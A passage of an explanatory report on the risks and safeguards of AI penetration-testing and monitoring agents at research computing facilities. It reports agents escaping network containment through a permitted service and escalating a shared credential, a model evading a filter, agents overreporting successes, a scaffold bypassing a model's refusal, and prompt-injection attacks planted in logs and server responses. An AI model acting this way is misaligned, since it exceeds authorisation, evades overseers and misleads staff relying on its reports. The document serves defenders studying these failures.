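The result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only five agent runs got far enough to report any findings, two of them by ARTEMIS. Even with no straying in those five runs, the true rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the Stanford agents had been as likely to stray as Mythos 5 was at AISI, there would still have been about a 31 per cent chance of all five runs staying in scope. The trial shows that an agent can complete a long test on a live research network without leaving its scope, but five runs are too few to show how reliably agents do so.

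### Why the incidents give no failure rate for commercial products

A facility cannot use any of these figures to determine how often a testing agent it buys will attack the wrong system. The tests at Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking in released products, and OpenAI never intended to release its main model. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the instructions were less detailed than a product's would be. Most of these differences probably make the observed rates higher than a commercial product's would be.

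Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its released models would have stopped all three of the incidents it studied in depth almost immediately, because the instructions described an attack. The same filters would presumably stop an authorised penetration test, so a company that sells a testing agent may need a model with weaker filters. That would bring its product closer to the conditions in which the incidents occurred.

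The scaffold can also weaken a safeguard. At Stanford, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, refused the task, while ARTEMIS carried it out using some of the same models. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffold and its prompts.

To estimate how often a product attacks systems outside its scope, testers would have to run it with its normal model, filters and instructions. Some tasks would need to have no permitted solution, and some forbidden machines would need to be within reach. These machines would be isolated copies, so that attacking them harmed no one. About 300 independent runs without a violation would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent strays in fewer than 1 per cent of runs under those conditions. A facility that tests weekly would need almost six years to collect 300 runs from its own use.

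## How can a security agent harm the facility it protects?

A security agent can cause harm without going beyond its authorized scope. A testing agent may crash a machine that it has permission to test, and a monitoring agent may shut down a healthy one. An intruder may plant text to manipulate either kind of agent, or steal its credentials. Even an agent that changes nothing can do harm if its report gives staff false reassurance.

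### Tests that crash equipment or alter data

A sweep, the simplest network test, sends a short message to every address to see which machines reply. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, describes two sweeps that went wrong. One, on a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, caused an arm on standby to swing through 180 degrees, but the person in the room was out of its reach. The other, in a chip factory, was meant only to list the machines, but it froze a control system and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers.

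Control systems are fragile partly because they are old. Duggan explains that they often have slow networks and processors that are generations behind, so a scan can overwhelm them. Their software may also contain errors that stay hidden until a scanner sends unusual input.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tested more than 30 controllers and power supplies from seven manufacturers. *(No) Security in Automation!?* (Lüders, 2008) reports that a standard vulnerability scan crashed the device in 17 per cent of tests. When flooded with traffic, a quarter of the controllers stopped responding until someone switched them off and on again. Controllers were more likely to lose contact while exchanging data, as they would be in normal use.

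If crashes were independent, a scan of ten controllers at a crash rate of 17 per cent would have an 84 per cent chance of crashing at least one (1 − 0.83¹⁰). Newer versions of the controllers' software often did better in CERN's tests, so current devices probably crash less often. But Lüders notes that operators can't always update working equipment.

Security tests can disrupt the systems they test, and this danger is harder to manage with an agent than with a scanner. Staff can try a scanner's fixed checks on a spare device first, but not the checks an agent devises during the test. Several sub-agents working at once may also overload a service that could have handled any one of them, as OpenAI's agents did to Artifactory in July 2026.

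Tests can damage data as well. Lin and colleagues warn that some tests of whether a database accepts hostile commands can change its records or delete whole tables, though they report no such loss at Stanford. Researchers could publish results based on a changed record before anyone noticed.

Duggan recommends replacing active tests of control systems with methods that send no traffic to them:

| Question | Usual test | Safer method |
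|---|---|---|
| Which machines are on the network? | Sweep every address | Read the tables in switches and routers, trace cables, or listen to existing traffic |
| What services do they run? | Probe each machine over the network | Check on the machine itself, or probe a duplicate |
| Do the services have known flaws? | Run a vulnerability scanner | Read the version number locally and look it up, or scan a duplicate |

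An agent could do much of this safer work, which is mostly reading configuration files and looking things up. But the evidence would be weaker, as it is whenever a test relies on version numbers.

### Defending against an attack that isn't happening

A monitoring agent that can act on its conclusions may isolate a healthy login node, locking out every user who depends on it. It may revoke a valid key and halt an overnight data transfer, or stop a calculation that has been running for days. Lüders gave a similar warning about older systems that automatically block suspicious traffic, which can occasionally stop production on a control network by misclassifying harmless traffic.

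The risk to supercomputers is so far mostly theoretical, but an experiment on cloud systems shows how it could arise. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models tools to read logs and run commands, and asked them to investigate faults. The test software intercepted the commands so that none took effect. Ten of the logs were benign, containing only ordinary errors and reports of incidents that staff had already resolved.

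Each model examined these harmless logs five times, for 50 runs per model. Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, issued a dangerous command in 44 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18 per cent. The other six models did so in at most 4 per cent. Dangerous commands included changing access permissions and deleting resources.

These rates are rough, because Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns and had told the models they could fix problems, so some of the commands may have been reasonable repairs. When Shah told the models to investigate and report without fixing anything, none issued a dangerous command on the harmless logs.

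### When does an automatic shutdown pay?

Suppose an alert has probability p of being a real intrusion. The agent can shut the system down at once or wait for a person to check. Let F be the harm from shutting down a healthy system, and D the extra harm a real intruder does during the wait. If the intrusion is real, staff will have to shut the system down anyway, so the harm from that shutdown is the same whether or not the agent waits, and it cancels out of the comparison.

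- Expected cost of acting at once: (1 − p)F
- Expected cost of waiting: pD

Acting at once is cheaper when pD is greater than (1 − p)F, which gives:

p > F / (F + D)

As an example with invented costs, suppose a cluster has 500 nodes that each cost $2 an hour to run. A false shutdown wastes 15 hours of work on every node, including the time to restart, so F, the cost of a false shutdown, is $15,000. An intruder does $2,000 of damage an hour, and staff take ten hours to respond at night, so D, the damage an automatic shutdown would prevent, is $20,000. Automatic shutdown then saves money on average only if the alert is more than 43 per cent likely to be real.

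The threshold depends heavily on what the agent does and how soon a person could check:

| Automatic action | Cost if the alert is false | Threshold if staff take 10 hours | Threshold if staff take 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one account | $100 | 0.5% | 9% |
| Stop the cluster when jobs save their progress regularly | $3,000 | 13% | 75% |
| Stop the cluster when jobs don't save their progress | $15,000 | 43% | 94% |

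The figures in the table apply only if each action fully stops the intruder. If suspending an account prevented only half the damage, D would be half as large and the threshold would roughly double.

In the earlier example of network alerts, 8.6 per cent of those left after triage were real. If an agent stopped the cluster at night for every remaining alert, the facility would lose an average of about $12,000 per alert when jobs don't save their progress. Suspending an account can be justified on much weaker evidence. A login with two independent warning signs had a 1 per cent chance of being a theft, which is above the 0.5 per cent threshold for suspension. If researchers' travel tends to produce both signs together, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent and the agent should wait.

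If an AI laboratory feared losing model weights worth $10 million during the ten-hour wait, its threshold for stopping the same cluster would be only 0.15 per cent. But the formula applies to one alert at a time, and the network example produced about 110 alerts a day after triage. Stopping the cluster for every alert would leave no time for computing, so the laboratory would do better to block outgoing connections automatically, which could keep the weights from leaving while jobs continued.

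The formula also depends on an accurate estimate of p. A facility should calculate p from how earlier alerts of the same kind turned out, because an agent's stated confidence may be far too high. An intruder who learns what triggers a shutdown could also cause one deliberately.

### Hostile text that steers an agent

Security agents have to read text that attackers write. A testing agent reads web pages and the banners that services send to identify themselves. A monitoring agent reads logs, which record the usernames people try and the web addresses they request. In prompt injection, someone places text in data like this, and an AI system follows it as if it were an instruction.

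A language model receives its operator's instructions and the data it is examining as a single sequence of text, so it may follow instructions planted in the data. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) traces this weakness to attention, the calculation that sets how much each piece of text influences the model's next word. That calculation has no separate term for whether text comes from a trusted source. Training can make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore them.

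Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested whether web servers could hijack an agent running on CAI, an open-source framework for security agents. They tried 14 kinds of hostile text ten times each. The attacks succeeded in 128 of 140 attempts (91 per cent) and took about 20 seconds on average. On a real network, many of them could have given the server's owner control of the tester's computer.

The researchers then added four layers of defence:

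- an isolated environment for the agent's commands
- a filter on what servers send back
- a block on writing suspicious scripts
- further checks on the agent's inputs and outputs, some of them by another AI model

With these defences in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, and the added delay was only about 12 milliseconds. But the defences were meant to stop these particular attacks, so the result is only weak evidence that they would stop new ones. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the protection fragile because any new ability in the model could open a way around it.

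At Stanford, Lin and colleagues did not see hostile content divert any agent from its task. This is only mildly reassuring, because the target was an ordinary university network, not one set up to attack agents.

Monitoring agents read a facility's logs, and an outsider without an account can plant text in those logs through a failed login or a web request. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) added four kinds of hostile text to artificial logs of attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then classified the logs, summarised them or recommended a response. Each combination of text type, task and defence was tested on 120 malicious logs.

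Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification, but 68 per cent of malicious logs were labelled harmless when they contained text that posed as a message from security staff. Summaries were the most vulnerable, and one kind of text distorted 96 per cent of them when there was no defence.

Pandey and Bhujang report that their best defence, which limited the model to a few fixed answers, reduced average success from 26.6 to 11.8 per cent. These averages include kinds of text that almost never worked, and an attacker would presumably choose one that did. The table therefore shows the most successful text for each task:

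| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommended response | Average over all texts and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 27% |
| Label log fields as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17% |
| Label fields and remove suspicious words | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13% |
| Label fields and allow only fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 12% |

By this measure, removing suspicious words works at least as well as restricting the answers, though chance could explain some of the small differences between them. The most effective hostile text still distorted at least a third of summaries under every defence.

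*Agents that can run commands.* The main part of Shah's experiment used 32 hostile texts, most of them disguised as repair advice, in five runs each. The table gives the share of runs in which the model's first dangerous command was exactly the one planted in the log:

| Model | Allowed to fix problems | Told only to investigate and report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
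| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Two short sentences in the instructions therefore protected most models better than the commercial filters did. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 texts and Google's detected none. Both detected the same texts when Shah presented them outside a log, so a facility should test a filter on realistic logs before relying on it.

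A model can also recognise hostile text and still issue dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged an attack in 115 of 160 runs and never ran a planted command, but in 31 runs it issued dangerous commands of its own. It issued none on the harmless logs, which suggests that the hostile text had influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on hostile logs (16 per cent) as on harmless ones (18 per cent). Much of its risky behaviour may therefore have been unrelated to the attack.

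Success rates can be far lower in other settings. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), people attacked many kinds of AI agent. Two common strategies, tried about 50,000 and 103,000 times, each succeeded in 3.4 per cent of attempts. But an attacker can write to a log repeatedly with almost no effort. If each attempt had an independent 3.4 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

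Both log experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may resist better. Models differed enough in Shah's test that a facility would need to measure its own. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* argues that safeguards designed for chatbots assume short exchanges, trustworthy input, a person in charge and text-only output, and that a testing agent can break all four assumptions. The survey also warns that hostile text could enter an agent's stored memory, though it argues this from how agents work and does not measure it. An agent like ARTEMIS, which starts each session from a summary of the last, might carry such text forward.

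### Credentials, findings and data in one place

A monitoring agent needs to read logs from across the facility, and one that responds to attacks also needs the power to lock accounts and stop machines. A testing agent may collect working credentials. Anyone who takes over such an agent gains its access and any credentials it has collected. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning's attacks, the hijacked agent sent its settings, including a key for a paid online service, to a hostile server.

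Conventional security software carries a similar risk. Check Point Research (2026) described FalconFlank, a technique that affects CrowdStrike's Falcon security product on recent versions of Windows. Falcon automatically removes small programs called macros from Microsoft Office documents, and an ordinary user could abuse that clean-up to gain higher privileges.

A testing agent's findings are also valuable to an intruder, especially where repairs are slow. Suppose an agent finds one new software flaw a week on a cluster that staff update once a year. Each flaw stays open for an average of 26 weeks, so the agent's list contains about 26 open flaws on average, along with the steps to reproduce them. More frequent testing makes the list longer unless repairs speed up too.

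Sensitive data may leave the facility even if nobody attacks the agent. If an outside company hosts the agent's model, that company receives all the text the model analyses, which can include passwords in configuration files, usernames in logs and fragments of unpublished research. ARTEMIS was instructed to keep all the data it collected on one computer, but its models ran on the servers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so those companies received whatever command output the models read. Hugging Face avoided this in July by running its forensic model on its own machines.

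### Criminals use the same tools

Many testing agents are free to download, so an attacker doesn't have to hijack the facility's own. *Crooks turn HexStrike AI into a weapon for fresh vulnerabilities* (Paganini, 2025) reports that in 2025 criminals used HexStrike AI, which connects language models to more than 150 security tools, to quickly exploit newly disclosed flaws.

In 2026, investigators also found traces of ARTEX, an open-source platform for authorised testing, in attacks on major South Korean banks, according to Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*. The attacks affected about 25,000 customers of Shinhan Bank, 119 of KB Kookmin Bank and 89 of Hana Bank. The security company CrowdStrike found that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used ARTEX and Claude to help steal data from South Korean financial firms, according to Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker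 Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*.

Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counts 2,557 systems that had hosted the platform, of which 1,608 were live and open to the internet during the research. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the count misses systems behind firewalls. Ten were misconfigured so that anyone could read their full databases, including the operators' instructions and the agents' steps. A facility that made the same mistake would reveal its own weaknesses to anyone who read its database.

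*How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency campaign with 292 objectives. Databases showed that the agents produced 400,791 messages and 230 findings without further prompting from the operators.

Neither ARTEX's developer nor the model companies could easily stop attackers from using the tool. The developer closed the source code after the bank attacks, but other people still maintain copies. Check Point's researchers saw safety filters respond only when an operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator switched to more permissive Chinese models.

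Lin and colleagues published ARTEMIS's code to give more defenders access to such tools. This helps universities that can't afford professional testers, and ARTEX's history suggests that withdrawing a tool after its release achieves little. But if a facility suppresses every alert that looks like its own agent's work, an intruder using the same tool will also go unnoticed. It is safer to exempt only activity from the agent's address during scheduled tests.

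### Reports that wrongly reassure staff

Agents can report successes that never happened. In the cryptocurrency campaign, ARTEX's agents sometimes mistook a successful response from an online service for proof that they had stolen money, and the campaign earned nothing. ARTEMIS made a similar mistake when it reported a failed login as a success. Such an error wastes staff time when an agent is searching for flaws, but it could do more harm when the agent is checking a repair, because staff would stop looking for a flaw that is still open.

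A report can also mislead by leaving something out. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, hostile text made 96 per cent of undefended summaries misleading. These summaries omitted the attack, described it mildly or concluded that no action was necessary, but none contained an explicit "harmless" label. Software that checked only for such a label would therefore have missed nearly all the successful attacks.

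An agent may also fail to report obstacles, such as an expired password or a scan that timed out. Some triage agents treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, and a testing agent could similarly conclude that a machine it failed to reach has no problems.

Suppose a facility has 1,000 machines, 200 of which have a serious flaw, and the agent detects half of the flaws on the machines it tests. The table compares a complete test with one in which the agent can't reach 400 typical machines and lists them as clean.

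| | Agent tests all 1,000 machines | Agent tests only 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed machines found | 100 | 60 |
| Machines listed as clean | 900 | 940 |
| Flawed machines among those listed as clean | 100 (11%) | 140 (15%) |

The incomplete test produces fewer findings, so staff who compare it with last month's complete one might conclude that security has improved. They could tell that the test was incomplete only if the report listed the 400 machines the agent never tested.

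## Which technical safeguards limit the damage?

Instructions, training and safety filters work only if the model responds to them as intended, but ordinary security engineering doesn't depend on the model's decisions. A firewall blocks a forbidden connection even if the agent treats it as permitted, and a read-only account can't delete a file. Most of these safeguards also make a test less useful, because a restricted agent may find fewer vulnerabilities.

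### Network rules that enforce the scope

The agent's commands should run on a dedicated machine that can reach the rest of the network only through a firewall. Staff enter the authorised addresses and times, and the firewall blocks everything else. The agent has no account on the firewall, so it can't easily change the rules. This setup limits the harm when an agent tries to act outside its scope, whether by mistake, on purpose or because hostile text steered it.

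An agent can bypass network controls through a service it is allowed to use. In July 2026, OpenAI's controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through Artifactory, a permitted service. OpenAI now puts high-risk research jobs behind two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster.

Once an agent has logged in to a supercomputer's login node, its next connection starts from that node and bypasses the agent's own firewall. The centre therefore also needs firewalls between its zones, or rules on the login node that apply to the agent's account.

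An address rule also can't control what the agent sends to an authorised machine. It will let through a command that deletes a table as well as a harmless database query.

Restricting the agent's network access also limits the test, because the agent can't download a tool it needs, look up a newly published flaw, or follow evidence to a machine the owner forgot to list. Staff can install tools and a database of known flaws in advance. The agent can report an unlisted machine and let staff decide whether to add it to the scope.

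### Short-lived credentials with few rights

Restricting an agent's permissions limits what it can do if it makes a mistake or is hijacked, and credentials that expire early give a thief less time to use them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026), joint guidance from security agencies in five countries, recommends giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials that expire when the job ends.

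The July incident shows the danger of sharing credentials. Many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same Artifactory credential, and agents exploited a flaw to turn it into administrator access. Sharing also makes it harder to tell which agent did what, and revoking a shared credential interrupts every job that uses it.

Narrow access can also contain behaviour that a monitor misses. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying situations in which an agent had misbehaved. In one case the system missed, the agent explored its owner's other machines without good reason. It also tried to enter colleagues' machines but failed, presumably because its credentials didn't work there. A credential that worked on only one machine would have kept it out of the owner's other machines too.

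The guidance also warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because an attacker could exploit an approval that is no longer valid. A central service should check each request instead.

Limiting an agent's rights also limits what the test can reveal. An agent with a student's account can't show what an intruder with an administrator's account could do, so a facility may need separate tests with different accounts. Credentials may also expire before the test ends. A 16-hour test like the ARTEMIS test would need three renewals if each credential lasted four hours. The service that renews them should confirm that the test is still authorised, so that the agent can't extend its own access.

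### Rate limits

Rate limits reduce the risk that an agent will overload a service, as OpenAI's agents did to Artifactory. The limit should be set on the network, where it covers all the sub-agents together. If each sub-agent were instead limited separately to ten probes a second, eight of them could still send 80 a second.

Slower scanning is the main cost. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 commonly used ports, the numbered connection points for services, on each of 8,000 machines. That takes eight million probes:

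| Limit for the whole test | Time to finish | Average gap between probes to the same machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 probes a second | 2.2 hours | 8 seconds |
| 100 probes a second | 22 hours | 80 seconds |
| 10 probes a second | 9 days | 13 minutes |

At ten probes a second, a weekly scan wouldn't finish before the next one was due. The average gap between probes to each machine can also be misleading, because an agent that scanned one machine at a time at 100 probes a second would send each machine all 1,000 probes within ten seconds. A separate limit for each machine prevents this while keeping the overall scan fast.

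A limit may also hide flaws that appear only under heavy load. Staff can look for those on a test copy.

### Test copies of fragile systems

A test on a copy can't crash the working system or alter its data. A full copy of a supercomputer is often impractical, but a smaller one may be enough for many tests. A centre with hundreds of identical compute nodes can take one out of service and let the agent test it aggressively. An instrument team can do the same with a spare controller.

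The copy may not have the same weaknesses as the real system. A default password or an incorrect permission may exist only on the real system, and staff can't learn from one isolated node how an intruder would move between many. When an agent finds a flaw on the copy, staff can check the version and settings of the real system without attacking it. They should also give the copy different passwords and artificial data, so that a compromised copy doesn't expose the real system.

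### Records that the agent cannot alter

An agent, or an intruder who takes it over, may delete or falsify the evidence of the agent's actions. In a hypothetical case from the joint guidance, someone asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

To prevent this, the scaffold, firewall and tested machines should each send their records to a separate server as events happen. The server accepts new entries, but the agent has no rights to change or remove old ones. Staff can also make later changes detectable by giving each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous code:

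hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ is its code, and H is a function for which finding two inputs with the same code is impractical. Changing entry 50 changes its code and every later one. Staff who keep the latest code on another system can detect the change even if an intruder recalculates all the codes on the log server.

The codes can't show whether an entry was true when the server received it or whether an event went unrecorded, so staff need to compare records from different sources. The firewall's records, for example, would show which machines an agent had listed as clean without reaching them.

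The log server has to be out of scope for this test, so staff should test separately whether an intruder could alter it. Complete records also take up a lot of space. They may contain passwords that the agent found, so the server needs strong protection.

### A stop mechanism outside the agent

Staff need to be able to stop an agent that ignores instructions or has taken over the machine it runs on. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

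OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), explains that the system checks whether a job still has permission each time the job requests model output. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests.

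The number of actions an agent can take before it stops is roughly its rate multiplied by the delay in stopping it. Agents averaged 5.3 actions a minute on the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion. At that rate, a 35-second delay allows about three more actions, and a delay of two and a half hours allows about 800. A rate limit therefore also gives staff more time to intervene.

Stopping the model may not stop a scan or script it has already started. A facility also needs to end those programs, cancel the agent's credentials and block its network connection. An abrupt stop can waste the test and leave behind temporary accounts or half-finished changes, so staff need the separate records to clean up.

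Refusing all requests after a failure is less safe for a monitoring agent than for a testing agent, because an intruder who disabled the stop system would also disable the monitoring. Rule-based alerts should therefore keep running on a separate system and go straight to staff when the agent is unavailable.

### Why the controls must be independent

One of OpenAI's main lessons from the July incident was that prevention, detection and response each need several controls that don't depend on one another. Suppose a hypothetical facility has three controls, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing during an incident. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

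Now suppose that one administrator account manages all three controls, and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of taking it over. The chance that every control fails is:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³ ≈ 1.01%

That is about 81 times higher than before. Adding a fourth control under the same account would lower it only to about 1.00 per cent, so separating the accounts would lower it far more. Even with separate accounts, an agent that can find unknown flaws might defeat several controls in the same way if they run the same software.

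Keeping the safeguards independent takes work, especially for a team of three or four people who manage everything. A university could have its central network staff control the agent's firewall and keep the log server outside the supercomputer's management zone. The supercomputing team would not need to grow, but central staff would have to make changes before each test.

### Separate testing and monitoring agents

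A testing agent and a monitoring agent should not share an account. If they did, a hostile server that hijacked the testing agent could also lock users out or switch off alerts.

Giving the testing and monitoring agents separate identities helps staff tell their activity apart and limits the damage if someone steals one agent's credentials. The monitor shouldn't automatically ignore the tester's activity, because the tester may act outside its scope.

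The testing and monitoring agents also need separate logs. A tester that can read the monitor's logs could identify which actions raise alerts and avoid them. Access to the tester's logs would show the monitor where to look, which would make its detection rate seem better than it is. Hostile text could also pass from one agent to the other through shared records or memory.

If the agents keep separate logs, staff can also use each authorised test to measure how well the monitor detects the tester's actions. If the tester's log contains 40 actions that should have raised an alert and the monitor flagged 30 of them, the detection rate for those actions was 75 per cent. Staff can compare the logs afterwards without giving either agent access to the other's. However, authorised tests create extra alerts for the monitor and its staff to handle.

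A facility can also divide the monitoring agent. The joint guidance suggests separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The reader examines logs, which may contain hostile text, but can't change anything. The actuator can suspend an account, but accepts only a fixed form that names the account and the action. Hostile text could still lead the reader to request the wrong suspension, but the reader couldn't pass an arbitrary command to the actuator.

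### A permission table for a supercomputing centre

The joint guidance recommends classifying actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, and having designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. The table applies this approach to a centre where many jobs don't save their progress. The permissions in the table are judgements based on known failures, and no trial has tested them as a set.

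| Action | Reversibility | Worst outcome | May the agent act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Changes nothing, but a leak is permanent | Passwords or personal data leave the facility | Yes, using read-only copies with known secrets removed |
| Scan lightly | Nothing to undo unless a device crashes | A control system freezes or moves equipment | Yes, at listed addresses and within rate limits, but never on control systems |
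| Confirm a flaw | Nothing to undo if the check only reads; changes to data may be permanent | Research data changes without anyone noticing | Only with an approved check that reads harmless data |
| Isolate a node | Staff can reconnect it, but running work may be lost | Users lose access, or a large job fails | No, but it may stop new jobs from starting on one compute node |
| Revoke a key | Staff can restore it, but interrupted transfers must restart | Administrators can't log in during an attack | It may suspend one ordinary user's key, but not an administrator's key or one used for automatic transfers |
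| Stop a job | Work since the last save is lost | Days of calculation are lost | No, but it may ask a person to stop the job |

Partial measures leave some risk. Keeping new jobs off a compute node lets the current job finish, but an intruder already on the node can stay there. Suspending an SSH key prevents new logins but doesn't normally end open sessions, so staff or the actuator must also close them.

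Even a small change can be hard to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user a place, and then couldn't reverse the change. Before allowing an agent to suspend keys, a centre should have staff practise restoring one.

The agent's permissions may need to change when the system does. If a job has run on 100 nodes for 48 hours without saving its progress, stopping it wastes $9,600 of computing time at $2 per node per hour. If the job saves its progress every hour, stopping it wastes at most $200, plus the time to restart. A centre where all jobs save regularly could reasonably let the agent stop jobs one at a time.

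The agent also needs a limit on repeated actions. Without one, an agent with permission to suspend a key could suspend hundreds in a row. A cap of three an hour, for example, would limit the damage from a mistake or an attempt to trigger false alarms, but it would slow the response to a real theft of many keys. Once the agent reaches the cap, a person should decide whether to continue.

### Which recommendations rest on tests?

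Official guidance on agents is recent and largely consistent. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the UK's NCSC urged organisations to use sandboxes, human oversight and tight access controls. In October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), set out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

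One of the ten is to verify containment before restarting agents after an incident, a step that might have stopped OpenAI's agents from getting out through the rebuilt Artifactory.

Agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the same agencies wrote several of them. CISA, NSA and NCSC all contributed to the joint guidance of May 2026. The guidance illustrates its advice with invented scenarios and doesn't measure how well its recommendations work. It also acknowledges that current methods for evaluating agent security are immature and that small changes in wording can affect the results.

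The joint guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out most uses of security agents on a supercomputer. After the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that agents could greatly help defenders, and advised starting with lower-risk uses and expanding autonomy as confidence grows. A centre could follow both recommendations by starting with an agent that reads a limited set of non-sensitive logs.

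For more specialised advice, the joint guidance lists CISA's principles for integrating AI into operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment) and a top ten for agent applications from OWASP, a foundation that publishes software-security guidance. NIST has begun a series on agent identity that includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, which is open for comment until 18 December.

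There is direct evidence for some safeguards. CERN's crash tests support using copies of fragile controllers, although they can't establish a safe scanning rate for another facility. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that OpenAI has measured its stopping time and used its strongest models to attack its own containment.

OpenAI has also tried having another model review actions that need extra permissions before the agent takes them. In preliminary tests on records from the July incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions it would have blocked. The reviewer is also a language model, so it may share the agent's weaknesses.

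The evidence for narrow credentials, separate logs and independent controls comes mostly from long experience in security and from individual incidents. It takes judgement to set the exact limits, such as how long a credential should last, how many keys an agent may suspend and which actions need approval.

Strict controls can also be expensive. OpenAI said in August that meeting higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A supercomputing centre with one testing agent needs far less strict controls, and it can test some of them itself. Before each run, a script can try to reach a forbidden address, use an expired credential and change an old log entry. All three attempts should fail. Staff can also trigger the stop mechanism and time how long the agent takes to stop. Twenty successful stops in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to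 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, so staff should also know how to disconnect the agent by hand.

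## Who authorises and supervises the agents?

Only someone with authority over the systems can authorise a test and set its scope, although a firewall can enforce that scope. Their permission separates a penetration test from a crime, because testers and intruders use much the same methods.

### What computer-misuse law forbids

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Ballard Spahr, explains that the act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The first offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires intent to gain unauthorised access, according to *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

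Permission protects a tester only within its limits. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors to concentrate on people who had no authorisation, or who knowingly went beyond the part of a system they were allowed to use. A testing agent with a student's account could easily go beyond the part that account is allowed to use, so the facility should write down the limits before the test. The rules should list the permitted addresses, dates and methods, name the people who can halt the test, and explain what to do with any credentials or personal data the agent finds. Cohen and colleagues also advise recording the risk assessment, the containment measures and the names of those who approved any reduction in safeguards.

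Outside testers may instead rely on a vulnerability-disclosure policy, in which an organisation publishes the systems they may test and the rules they must follow, and usually promises not to take legal action against those who comply. A bug-bounty programme also pays for valid findings. Lin and colleagues ran their test under Stanford's policy, which protected the testers but prohibited excessively disruptive or destructive actions.

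A tester without an invitation has less protection. Under the Justice Department's 2022 policy, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test or fix a flaw and designed to avoid harm. But Krebs on Security (2022) reported legal experts' warnings that researchers can't use the policy as a defence in court and that it doesn't prevent civil claims. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, a bug-bounty company, is promoting similar protection for people who study flaws in AI systems. This protection would not necessarily help someone who uses an AI agent to test other systems.

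### Consent on shared research systems

Unlike a company that owns its whole network, a research facility often can't authorise a test of its entire network, because its users, data and login services connect it to systems that belong to others.

| What the agent reaches | Who needs to agree to a test |
|---|---|
| A login node that the facility owns | The facility |
| A rented cloud machine | The facility, within the cloud provider's rules on testing |
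| A partner's cluster on a private link | The partner |
| The login service of a user's home university | The university |
| An account at another centre, through a researcher's stored SSH key | The other centre |

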